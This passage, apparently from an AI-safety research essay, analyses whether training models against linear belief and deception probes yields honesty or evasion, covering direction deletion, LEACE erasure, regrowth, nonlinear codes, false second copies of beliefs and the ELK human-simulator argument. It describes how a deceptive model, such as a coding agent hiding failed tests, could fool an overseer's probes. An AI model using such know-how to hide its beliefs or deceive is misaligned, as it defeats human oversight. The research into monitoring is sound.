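A probe can also read a different encoding of a property from the one the model uses. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studied how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", which requires knowing whether the subject is singular or plural. Linear probes could read this almost perfectly from both nouns and verbs, but along different directions, which were nearly opposite in the early layers and mostly at right angles later. Deleting the noun directions from the noun made BERT worse at agreement, but deleting them from the verb did not, and neither did deleting the verb directions from the noun.

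Probes fitted to nouns and verbs together read both almost perfectly, but deleting what they detected had little effect at the verb. A probe that works across positions may therefore still miss the encoding that the model relies on at one of them.

### Deleting one direction and deleting them all

Both studies removed many directions, but a linear probe for a yes-or-no belief reads only one. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting one direction can achieve little. In its example, a layer writes the same value y twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe fitted to the first coordinate fails once that coordinate is deleted, but a refitted probe reads y from the second. If later components also read y from the second coordinate, the deletion doesn't affect the model's behavior.

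Jiang tested this on small transformers and recurrent networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After the first probe's direction was deleted, refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. The networks lost between 0% and 4.9% of their own accuracy on the first two tasks. On the bracket task, a transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy, even though a refitted probe was still perfect.

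This supports the rival argument, since a network can lose a probe's direction, keep the information, and often do its task nearly as well as before. The deletions may even overstate how much evasion would hurt performance, because Jiang's networks had no chance to adapt to them. In a model still in training, the later parts that use the value could learn to read it from another direction that still carries it.

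Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, and got the opposite result. On the first two tasks, removing up to 100 of the 128 directions reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and design. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. So the networks needed the information that linear probes could read, but not any single direction. In one training run, a network kept solving its task after linear probes had fallen to chance, which suggests that it also had a nonlinear code. These experiments support the claim that models rely on linearly readable information, but they weaken the argument that this reliance helps any particular linear probe.

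Developers who choose the layer where a probe is most accurate may be choosing one where a model can evade the probe with little loss of performance. In Mamba-130M, a pretrained recurrent model that Jiang fine-tuned to count brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The same deletion at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points. In a transformer of similar size, the most accurate probe was also several layers above the layer where deletion lowered accuracy most.

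### Truth probes in larger models

*Decodability is Not Causality* comes closest to testing a lying model. It examines a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Deleting the probe's entire direction changed the model's answer on 18% of statements and left it the same on the rest.

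The researchers also broke the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features. They compared the effects of deleting two groups of 16 features. Deleting the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction shifted its score by 16% and changed 6% of answers. Deleting features that ranked highly for both alignment with the probe and influence on the model's output shifted the score by only 5% but changed 12% of answers. Per answer changed, deleting the first group shifted the score more than six times as much as deleting the second. A model under pressure to lower the score could therefore achieve part of the reduction by changing features that have little effect on its answers.

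Removing the probe's direction didn't make the model honest. When its answers did change, they usually changed from "true" to "false", whether or not that was correct, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Jayabahu found a similar mismatch by adding directions instead of deleting them, in a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to lie to rivals. On trials where the true bit was 1, adding the direction from a probe fitted on both allies and rivals could move the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%. The direction from a probe fitted only on allies could move it between 16% and 93%, although that probe read the truth less accurately. Adding a direction may just push the model towards one of the two answers, so these results don't establish which direction it uses for the bit. Even so, the best direction for reading a belief can be a weak one for changing behaviour.

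*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same mismatch in vision models that count objects: probes can read the count from some final-layer activations that no longer affect the answer, but recover little from some middle-layer activations that do.

### Why a deception signal has less protection than a belief

A lying model still needs b, but it may not need a signal that marks the answer as a lie. In the small model, a liar that always answers y = −b has no use for such a signal, because it would never change and so would carry no information. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a related distinction between features that help cause deception and features that are a "side product" of it. Either kind could be active whenever a model deceives. No later component uses a side product, so the model can lose it without changing its answers.

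A model that lies selectively, with y = bz, needs something like a deception signal, since z determines when it lies. But z may be read only by the component that produces the answer. Moving z to another direction would then require changing only that component and the one that writes z. A belief such as "the tests failed" might also affect what the model does next, what it predicts the user will find, and how it answers later questions. Each use adds a component that must still read the belief correctly after it moves.

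There may also be no single z. A model could predict how a user will react to each possible answer and choose the one that best serves its own goals. If it chooses a false answer, it has deceived the user without any step that represents deception as such. Training against signs of deception could then remove each sign in turn but leave the general ability to plan, which the model also needs for honest work.

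We are also less certain what a deception probe detects. In one control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that said nothing about the secret bit, so there was no difference in lying for a probe to detect. Probes built from instructions to be honest or deceptive still distinguished the two instructions. They may have been detecting the instruction, which a model can stop representing after it has determined what to output.

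The main reply is that keeping up a lie over a long conversation requires a model to remember which of its statements were false and who heard them, keep later statements consistent with them, and avoid acting on them itself. More of the model's computation would then use a deception signal, which would give the signal the same kind of protection as a belief.

Steering experiments give this reply some support. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on maths problems it could solve, after instructing it to answer some of them wrongly on purpose. Adding or subtracting a deception probe's direction in the residual stream changed the share of dishonest answers to as low as 5% or as high as 96%. The effect was smaller on a multiple-choice test, with a decrease of 22% or an increase of 27%. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025),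 a similar intervention raised honesty from 20% to 60% in a model prompted to lie. Turning off selected attention heads lowered the model's rate of lying towards its ordinary rate of false answers.

Steering along these directions changes whether a model lies, so they have a causal role. But steering doesn't show that lying requires these particular directions. A model could encode the same signal along another direction, adjust the few components that read it, and lie as before.

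Other evidence points the other way. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, fitted probes to lies in small language models and found that they transferred to other model families with an average AUROC of 0.933. Yet adding the deception direction to an honest answer produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a lie produced no truthful answers in another eight. We would expect this if the direction were a side product of lying. However, eight attempts is very few, and the lying prompts shared a role-play template that the probes may have detected instead of the lies.

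Nyoma also reports a sign of deception that doesn't depend on any one direction. It is residual rank, the share of variation in a model's activations that falls outside their eight strongest directions. In GPT-2, the same wrong answers scored more than twice as high when they were lies by a model that had learned the right answers as when they came from a model that had learned only the wrong ones. In three newer models, lies scored 1.4 to 2.6 times as high as honest answers. Longer prompts also raise residual rank, but in the one model where Nyoma matched prompt lengths, every lie still scored higher than the honest answer to the same question. If this holds up in larger models, knowing the truth while saying something else may take up extra room in the activations. Moving a belief or a deception signal to another direction wouldn't hide that, because rotating all the activations together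 doesn't change their residual rank.

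## The cost of making a belief unreadable to every linear probe

A model can evade one linear probe by storing the belief along a different direction, but an overseer can fit a new probe to the trained model. To hide the belief from every linear probe, the model has to either encode it nonlinearly, so that no weighted sum of activations can pick it out, or stop representing it. The nonlinear encoding requires a decoder. If the model stops representing the belief, no part of it can use the belief, including whatever produces the lie.

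How well a belief is hidden depends on what the overseer is willing to try. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire distinguish five levels of monitoring, each of which drops one more part of the original probe.

| Level | What the overseer changes | What becomes detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | a belief that has stayed where it was |
| 2 | the probe's direction | a belief that has moved |
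| 3 | also the type of probe, from linear to nonlinear | a nonlinear code at the same layer |
| 4 | also the layer | a belief that another layer holds in readable form |
| 5 | also the model: a separate one reads the input or output | signs in the text, which are not evidence of what the trained model represents |

The list may not be complete. A model might mix a belief with several other features at once, or spread it over layers or tokens, and each of these methods would presumably need its own monitor.

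### Deleting everything a linear probe can use

Fel and colleagues deleted a feature's direction from a network's activations at one layer and let training continue, to see where the network would move the feature. Deletion is the limiting case of a strong penalty on that direction. Its effect depends heavily on which direction they delete.

For a yes-or-no belief, no linear probe can beat guessing if the average activation is the same when b is +1 as when it is −1. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, makes those averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give the formula for a feature with two values:

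h′ = μ + (I − S⁻¹ t tᵀ S)(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and S is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. Multiplying by S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and t is the direction in which the rescaled activations vary together with the feature. The formula removes the component along t, then undoes the rescaling.

So deleting one direction is enough, provided it is the right one. In Jiang's example of a layer that writes the same value twice, h = (y, y), deleting the first coordinate leaves the second intact. But the activation varies with y along (1, 1), so deleting that direction removes both copies.

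A fitted probe usually points in a different direction from the one along which the activations vary with the feature. In a small network, Fel and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.27 to 0.52 between that direction and the direction of a least-squares probe. Deleting the probe's direction didn't change the network's accuracy, and a new linear probe could still read the feature perfectly (an R² of 1.00, where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the probe explains). Linear probes could no longer read the feature once the other direction was deleted. This favours the rival argument, because a penalty on a probe's score acts on the probe's own direction, which the network could lose without becoming less accurate.

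### Why a moved belief grows back quickly

The first proposition in Fel and colleagues' theory describes what happens after a deletion that does remove the feature. It can be written in the small model's symbols. The layer adds the vector au to the activation when b is +1 and subtracts it when b is −1. Training continues with some direction q deleted from everything the later layers receive, so their input is Ph = h − (q·h)q. A linear readout w computes the answer ŷ = w·Ph. The correct answer y contains βb and terms for other features, and the error on one example is e = ŷ − y.

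The belief affects the answer only through b (Pw·au). With squared loss, gradient descent therefore changes au at the rate

−average(e b) · Pw

Right after the deletion, the answer lacks exactly the term βb. If the rest of the answer is as good as it can be, the average of e b is −β, because b² is always 1. The rate is then β Pw.

Pw is the part of the readout that survived the deletion. The readout already uses it for other features, so the belief regrows there without needing a new component to read it. Even if the deletion was perfect and left no trace of the belief, regrowth starts at full speed and slows only as the error shrinks. There is no gradient along q, so the old encoding does not change.

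If Pw has length 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the readout stays fixed, each step restores a tenth of what is still missing, so the belief regains half its influence on the answer after 7 steps and 90% after 22. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. In Fel and colleagues' simulation, the correlation between the feature and the number the readout relies on rose from 0.02 to 0.32 almost at once and later reached 0.61.

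Residual streams make regrowth easier. Because each layer adds to the stream, the same training signal reaches every layer below the deletion and pushes each of them to write the belief back along Pw. The layers above the deletion can also rewrite it, even along q. An overseer would have to delete the belief again at every later layer to keep it out of the stream.

Regrowth is slower when other features correlate with b, because the model first makes up for the loss by relying more on those substitutes and only later shifts back to b. At a correlation of 0.95, the second phase is 39 times slower than the first. A short training run may therefore restore almost all of the lost performance without fully restoring the belief. If training stops when the substitutes are contributing most, the model has regained 98% of its lost performance but only 53% of its reliance on b.

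Regrowth along Pw also changes the earlier comparison with honesty, which counted squared changes to the weights. Honesty required a total change of 4, and moving the belief to a direction that nothing yet read required 2 + k, where k is the number of components that use the belief. If the layer instead writes along directions the components already read, none of them has to change. Suppose the probe is perfectly aligned with the belief, and the surviving parts Pw₁ to Pwₖ have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The layer then has to add their sum, which has a squared length of k, and remove the old vector, for a total of k + 1. Evasion is then a smaller change than honesty if one or two components use the belief, and an equal change if three do. But if all k components read their other inputs along the same direction, one new vector works for all of them, and the total is 2 however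 large k is. Having many uses therefore makes a belief harder to move only if the components differ in what else they read. This is a derivation from the small model, not a published result.

### What repeated refitting does

A belief that has regrown this way is represented linearly, so a refitted probe can find it and a fresh deletion can remove it. Fel and colleagues tested what happens when the deletion is updated to track the feature, recomputing the deleted direction at regular intervals over 6,000 training steps. Their network had one ReLU block (a small nonlinear layer that sets negative numbers to zero) below the deletion, another above it, and a linear readout at the end. They trained it to predict a yes-or-no label from several core features and one unwanted feature, all of which carried information about the label.

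| Interval between refits | Linear probe's R² | Accuracy right after a fresh deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | about 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. With long intervals between refits, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding of the feature. With short intervals, it kept using the feature in a form that linear probes couldn't read but a nonlinear probe could, with an R² of 0.99.

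The accuracy of 0.50 is lower than ignoring the unwanted feature would give, because the regrown feature shares a direction with the core features and deleting it also removes part of them. If the network trains for a long time without a refit, the directions slowly separate and a new deletion does less damage.

This experiment used a single random seed, and a second one with five seeds makes the boundary between 10 and 20 steps look less firm. With refits every 20 steps, all five networks first rebuilt the feature linearly, and a linear probe had an average R² of 0.89 to 0.98 just before each refit through step 500. They then switched to a nonlinear code, and between steps 600 and 800 every network came within 0.01 of the best possible accuracy even right after a fresh deletion. By the end, the linear probe's R² was 0.12 to 0.27 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.95 to 0.96. The longer interval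 delayed the nonlinear code by several hundred steps but didn't prevent it.

In the networks where the deleted direction stayed fixed, a linear probe read the feature with an R² of 1.00 by step 100. The nonlinear code shrank because it was not useful to the network.

### Why a nonlinear code costs more

Writing the code takes almost no extra work. Any ReLU layer that reads two features together produces a faint combination of them as a by-product, even before training. In an untrained network with the linear signal deleted, a nonlinear probe could read the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. In the trained networks, this by-product made up 8–9% of the activation's size just after the first deletion, and repeated refitting raised it to 27–29%.

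The difficulty is in reading the code. It has no correlation with b, so a linear readout can't recover b from it, and training gives the readout no gradient towards using it. Fel and colleagues confirmed this by removing the ReLU block above the deletion and refitting every 20 steps. After about 600 steps, accuracy had fallen to between 0.50 and 0.51, which is chance. In a related run with refits every 10 steps, the network's accuracy was 0.50 even though a nonlinear probe could still read the feature with an R² of 0.93, so the information was present but the network couldn't use it. The network did worse than one that had never had the feature, because each time the feature regrew linearly, the next deletion also hit the core features.

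A decoder doesn't take much capacity. Fel and colleagues cite a result that four hidden units can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy if their activation function is smooth. At a width of 4,096, the weights into and out of four units come to 32,768 numbers, about four times what it takes to specify a rank-one change to a square weight matrix. If 20 components each needed their own decoder, the total would be 655,360 numbers, or about 4% of one such matrix. This arithmetic ignores interference from other features. Codes that combine more features need larger decoders. Multiplying n numbers takes on the order of 2ⁿ units in a network with a single hidden layer, but only on the order of n in a deep network.

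The larger difficulty is the time training takes. Strengthening the code lowers the training loss only if some component can decode it, and building a decoder lowers the loss only if the code is already strong enough to be useful, so both gradients start close to zero. Linear regrowth avoids this problem because the component that reads it exists from the first step. Earlier work on simple networks with Gaussian inputs found that training stays on a long plateau before the network learns a product, and that the plateau lengthens as the number of inputs grows.

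Honesty doesn't need a decoder to form first either. In the small model, the penalty for disagreement between the answer and the probe falls as soon as the answer moves towards the probe's reading or the activation moves towards the lie. Training against a linear probe therefore begins as a competition between honesty and moving the belief. A nonlinear code can matter only if both have gone long enough without satisfying the training objective.

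A nonlinear probe's success doesn't prove that the network uses the code, since such a probe did almost as well on an untrained network. The network's accuracy just after a fresh deletion is more informative. If it stays above the best possible without the feature, the network must be getting the feature in a form that linear deletion doesn't remove.

### Linear readability returns in later layers

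A code that needs a decoder exposes the belief again wherever the model decodes it and writes the result back to the stream. Fel and colleagues observed this in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, which they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In their 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test images included mismatched pairs, and after ordinary training the model got only 51.6% right on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

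With LEACE applied at layer 9 and the whole model free to adapt, the probe's original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 for detecting the background, and a refitted linear probe had 0.59. Nonlinear probes at the same layer stayed above 0.98. LEACE had made the average activations for the two backgrounds equal, but the two sets of activations still spread around that average in different directions, which a nonlinear probe can detect. Both linear probes worked again within two layers.

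*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar return in a model that nobody had trained against erasure. The model, AION-1, uses brightness measurements and images to estimate how far away galaxies are. It relies on a galaxy's apparent size. Replacing the image with a compact blob of the same brightness cut the R² of its estimates from 0.931 to 0.556. When the researchers erased the linear information about size after the first of the model's twelve blocks, size was linearly readable again one layer later. The later layer may have decoded a nonlinear version or computed size again from the rest of the activation.

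If an overseer probes several layers, the model can't keep the belief hidden while relying on a single shared decoder. Each component that uses the belief has to decode it internally and output only what it computes from the belief.

A nonlinear code is less useful near the end of a network. If only a linear readout follows, the code can't affect the output, so training doesn't favor one. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the last layer of DINOv2 and of a second image model, refitting it at every step, and found no sign of a nonlinear code. A nonlinear probe never beat a linear one by more than 0.004 AUROC. But they measured this just before the erasure, where the linear probe already scored above 0.96, so a nonlinear code could hardly have produced a large gap.

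### Losing the belief, and what goes with it

A model can also satisfy the probe by no longer representing the belief. One cost is damage to whatever is stored nearby. Let u be the belief's direction and f the direction of a feature that the model has to keep, both of length 1, with cosine ρ between them. Then

f = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) s

where s is a direction at right angles to u. Suppose a linear map M removes the belief and keeps the other feature, so that Mu = 0 and Mf = f. Applying M to both sides leaves f = √(1 − ρ²) Ms. The map must therefore stretch anything that lies along s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). Samanta and colleagues prove that this is the smallest worst-case amplification that any such map can have, and that one map achieves it.

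| Cosine ρ between the two features | Least amplification | Growth in the power of noise along s | Strength left in the kept feature if the model simply deletes u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 times | 1.33 times | 87% |
| 0.9 | 2.29 times | 5.3 times | 44% |
| 0.99 | 7.09 times | 50 times | 14% |

For most pairs of features, the amplification needed is negligible. At a width of 4,096, random directions have a typical cosine of 1/64, which requires an amplification of only 1.0001. The bound matters when a belief's direction lies close to that of a feature the model needs, and regrowth tends to produce such pairs. In DINOv2 under repeated LEACE, the cosine between the background's direction and the bird's rose from 0.04 to 0.39. By the formula, this raises the minimum amplification from 1.001 to 1.09, which is still small.

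If the two features lie on the same line, no linear map can separate them. Samanta and colleagues built this case in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed 16 features into 4 numbers, with features A and B pointing in exactly opposite directions. Across 30 such networks, LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, but more than doubled the squared error on A.

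Training silenced B in a simpler way. Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on B's output and at first kept the encoder, the part that writes the hidden layer, fixed. The output stopped tracking B (an AUROC of 0.504) and A was unaffected, but a linear probe on the hidden layer still scored 0.867. Resetting only the output's bias to its old value brought the output's AUROC back to 0.820. The result was different when training could also change the encoder. To find out why, they took the silenced networks and trained the encoder on only some of the outputs.

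| What training could change | Strength of B in the hidden layer | Linear probe | Decision-tree probe | Decision-tree probe with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Encoder and decoder | 0.002 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Both, using only the losses of the other 15 outputs | 0.003 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The same, with B absent from the inputs | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
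| Both, using only B's own loss | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

B shrank to about a hundredth of its original strength, and the accuracy of linear probes fell nearly to chance. A more flexible probe still found some of B in the networks, but a little noise erased it.

The pressure to drop B came mostly from the other outputs. B was statistically independent of the other features, so it couldn't help reconstruct them, but it shared their space and disturbed their values. Samanta and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, this disturbance adds an error proportional to the square of B's strength, and that gradient descent shrinks every part of B that affects the other outputs. Dropping B reduced the error only slightly. Networks that could change their encoders but had no penalty on B ended with an average squared error of 0.0165 on the other features, against 0.0152 for those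 that had dropped B.

Losing a belief that nothing else uses therefore brings a slight benefit. But if a liar depends on the belief, losing it means losing everything the belief was good for. In Fel and colleagues' five-seed experiment, giving up the unwanted feature would have lowered the best possible accuracy from 0.792 to 0.608, and the networks encoded the feature nonlinearly instead.

DINOv2 did lose information when it had a good alternative. One of Fel and colleagues' penalties multiplied how strongly the answer responded to the background's direction by how much of the activation lay along it. The product is zero if either quantity is, so the model could either stop using the background or stop representing it. At the last layer, it mostly stopped representing it. The AUROC of both linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, with a difference of at most 0.02 between them.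 The model could do without the background because the bird itself was enough to answer the question. A model that no longer needs to lie may similarly be able to do without a deception signal, though it would still need most of its beliefs about the world.

### The dispute over refitting probes

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda worries more about methods that regularly refit their probe, for instance every 100 steps, than about those that keep it frozen. He expects that developers can probably fit a new probe that works after training against a frozen one. But he thinks refitting during training would likely produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all, which could also break other interpretability tools. He adds that refitting, unfortunately, would probably make the training more effective.

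A commenter objected that Nanda hadn't given an argument for this. Training against a probe can achieve what the developer wants without changing the representations, shift them in a way that a refitted probe can still read, or shift them in a way that refitting can't fix. Nanda was willing to risk an unfixable shift when training against a frozen probe, so the commenter asked why that risk should be much higher after a fixable shift. A model that has shifted once will probably shift again, but if the first shift was linear, the next might be too. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts far more pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually destroy it.

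The five-seed experiment provides the argument the commenter asked for. All five networks responded with linear shifts for about 25 refits before they changed to a nonlinear code, so a series of fixable shifts did not guarantee that the next would be fixable. Each refit deleted whatever linear encoding the network had just rebuilt but left the nonlinear code untouched, so that code could keep growing from one refit to the next.

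That network was under stronger pressure than a model trained against a probe would be. Fel and colleagues deleted the feature, and the network had no other way to reach high accuracy, whereas a dishonest model can satisfy a probe by becoming honest. In their language-model experiments, which included a probe refitted after every update, nonlinear probes beat refitted linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The gap was about the same without any training against harmfulness.

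The commenter also asked about refitting constantly and sending gradients through the refitting, as a reader had suggested to Byrnes. Fel and colleagues' results give little support to that reader's doubt that training would often find a nonlinear code. The loss was nearly flat at first in the direction of such a code, but all five runs found one within 800 steps. However, those runs held the deleted direction fixed between refits, so they don't test whether gradients through the refitting would have made honesty, or giving up the feature, easier than learning a nonlinear code.

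## The cost of holding a true belief and a false one side by side

A model can also fool a belief probe without hiding the belief, by keeping the true value where its own components read it and writing a false value where the probe reads. This requires room in the activation for a second value and computation to work out what that value should be. The second value needs very little room, but working it out can be much more demanding. An older debate about training AI systems to report what they know depends on nearly the same comparison.

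### Room for a second value

A network can store more features than a layer has dimensions if the features' directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones along overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, readings of the others shift slightly.

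In a wide layer, random directions overlap little. At a width of 4,096, the typical cosine between them is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. If a model writes −b along a random new direction, a component that reads b therefore typically gains or loses less than 2% of its signal. Language models seem to rely heavily on superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition in all four families of open models they analysed. These models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions.

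Interference grows as more features become active. If n other features are active at strength 1 along random directions, their combined effect on a reading of b has a standard deviation of about √(n/d). With 100 active features and a width d of 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.156, compared with a signal of 1. Adding a false copy of b raises the number of features to 101 and the standard deviation to 0.157.

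Features that are stored but inactive cost even less. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives a width that is enough for linear probes to read all N stored features when n of them are active. Without other noise, every reading has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2n/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

With a million stored features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires 153 dimensions per active feature, so a width of 4,096 has room for 26 active features at a time. If the model also stored a false copy of each feature, the requirement would rise to 158 dimensions, leaving room for 25. The bound is conservative and assumes random directions, so real capacities may differ, but false copies take up much room only when they are active at the same time.

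The guarantee covers typical combinations of features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that if linear readings must be accurate for every possible combination, the width must grow almost with the square of the number of active features, so doubling that number takes about four times the width. A model that kept an active false copy of every active feature could run into this limit, but a model that lies about a few things would not.

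### Putting the false value where the probe reads

The model can't choose a random direction for the false value, because the value has to lie along v, the direction the probe reads. Garg and colleagues point out that two features interfere when the direction that carries one overlaps with the direction used to read the other. A false value along v therefore disturbs every component that reads along v. If the probe is well aligned with the direction the model uses, those are the components that need the true value, b.

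The earlier count of squared changes to the weights shows how much this adds. Suppose the probe and all k components read along u, and the model always lies. The layer used to write b along u. It must now write −b along u and b along a new direction u′, so its weights change by −2u + u′, which has a squared length of 5. Each component must then recover its old reading from the new activation, and the smallest change to its weights that does so has a squared length of 2.

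| Response to the probe | Squared change to the weights | k = 1 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Moving the belief | 2 + k | 3 | 22 |
| Second copy | 5 + 2k | 7 | 45 |

Making the answer honest is always a smaller change here than adding a second copy. Reversing what the layer writes along u is already a change of 4, the same as making the answer honest, and the model still has to store the true value somewhere.

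This changes if the probe is not aligned with the components. When the angle between u and v is θ, the layer can reverse the probe's score and adjust the rest of what it writes so that the components receive exactly what they did before. The squared change is (1 + cos θ)/(1 − cos θ), however many components use the belief. At 60 degrees it is 3. It falls below the squared change needed for honesty at about 53 degrees, where the probe still has an AUROC of 0.96 if a = 2σ. Silencing the probe took less change than honesty beyond about 27 degrees, so reversing its score requires about twice the angle. The two probes that Jayabahu fitted to the same models were 54 to 58 degrees apart, so if a model used the direction of one, the other would be just far enough away for reversal to take less change than honesty. Like the earlier count, these figures are derived from the small model and depend on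 its units.

### Honest answers and predicted opinions

The count treats the false value as −b, which is trivial to compute, but most lies take more than negating a belief. Suppose a coding agent knows that its tests failed and wants its overseer to think they passed. If the overseer also probes the agent's beliefs about the error log, the bug and the release date, each of those beliefs needs a false value too. The false values have to be consistent with each other and with whatever the overseer can check. To find them, the model has to work out what the overseer would accept in that context, which an honest model doesn't have to do because it already has all the values it needs.

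*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), often called ELK, compares these two kinds of computation using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor receives camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, but to predict it correctly the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. Developers therefore train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can label only situations that people understand.

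Two different reporters fit those labels. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to predict what a person watching would believe. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but different answers when a plan fools people. If people mislabel some of the training data, the human simulator fits that data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

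The false second copy has to contain the value an overseer would accept, which is what the human simulator outputs. So arguments that the direct translator is simpler or faster than the human simulator are also arguments that honesty is simpler or faster than keeping a convincing false copy. An earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, identifies a difficulty for these arguments, which is that predicting how a person would answer is also natural for an AI to learn, especially if its task already requires it to predict people. Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, so they start with much of what a human simulator needs.

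### Description length

The direct translator seems at first to have the shorter description, because it has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, while the human simulator has to specify a person's whole model of the world and how that person draws conclusions from footage. A penalty on complexity, such as one on the size of the reporter's weights, should then favour honesty.

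Christiano and colleagues reply that the predictor may be very large. The human simulator's length depends only on the person, while the translator's also depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from the person's. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents rigid bodies, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. At some point the translation becomes longer than a complete description of the person.

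Let H be the length of the human's model, including the procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and T the length of the translator. Honesty saves H − T. The translator can be shorter if it reuses more of the predictor's work, but T can't fall below zero, so the saving can't exceed H. H is the same for a small predictor and a large one, so this limit doesn't rise as models grow. The saving in computation time has no such fixed limit, because the translator can save all the computation that the simulator uses for inference, and a simulator with a bigger computer can use more.

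### Computation time

To answer even one question, the human simulator has to infer what a person would conclude from everything in the footage. The translator can look up the relevant part of what the predictor has already inferred. Looking things up also becomes slow if the predictor is huge, because with 10¹³ variables, almost any question might involve a great many of them. But the simulator can't do perfect inference either. Its answers improve with more computation, and the translator can reuse the computation the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues thought this argument was much more promising than the one from description length.

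Their counterexample is a training set that is too easy. If the simulator can answer every training question correctly with a modest, fixed amount of inference, the translator's advantage stops growing. Very hard questions don't necessarily help. If a scene contains an encrypted message that neither the person nor the predictor can read, neither reporter can answer questions about what it says. The training data would need questions that are hard to answer by simulating a person but easy to answer by looking inside the predictor.

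The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger takes up this argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. One reply in the wider discussion is that the translator must be faster than the simulator and also a better use of additional description length than any other change that would make the simulator faster or more accurate, such as a shortcut for common scenes.

The result also depends on how program length is weighed against running time. One proposal measures how accessible a piece of knowledge is by adding a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs. A 6-bit program that runs for 8 steps scores 6 + 3 = 9. By this measure, a translator that is 20 bits longer than the simulator has to run about a million times faster to get the same score.

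### Making the false account harder to maintain

Other penalties in the ELK report are based on the extra work a false account requires. One compares a reporter's answers across situations. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious to a person in one and invisible in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only in the first, which looks suspicious when an overseer sees both answers. A reporter that can't predict which other situations the overseer will compare has to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of them.

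Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter could still find a consistent story, in some cases with less work than translation requires, though they call their argument for this far from watertight. A later reply is more pessimistic. A reporter could imitate people on questions people can answer and use a simple invented world for the rest. Inventing that world is still extra work that an honest reporter avoids, so the penalty can only help honesty.

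Timing might also expose a false account. A reporter that predicts a person's opinion has to wait until the predictor has computed what the person will see, while an honest one can answer as soon as the predictor has computed what happens. A penalty on using late results should therefore favour honesty. But the penalty may fail if a skilled thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond, because the predictor then computes what the person will believe before it computes whether the diamond is stolen.

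A third idea is that developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. This would favour the translator, which works only with a predictor that stores its knowledge in the expected places, over the human simulator, which works with any predictor that produces the same footage. A dishonest reporter could get round the penalty by memorising what the real predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other. It may not need to memorise much, because in the original version of the penalty, checking the predictor's size is enough.

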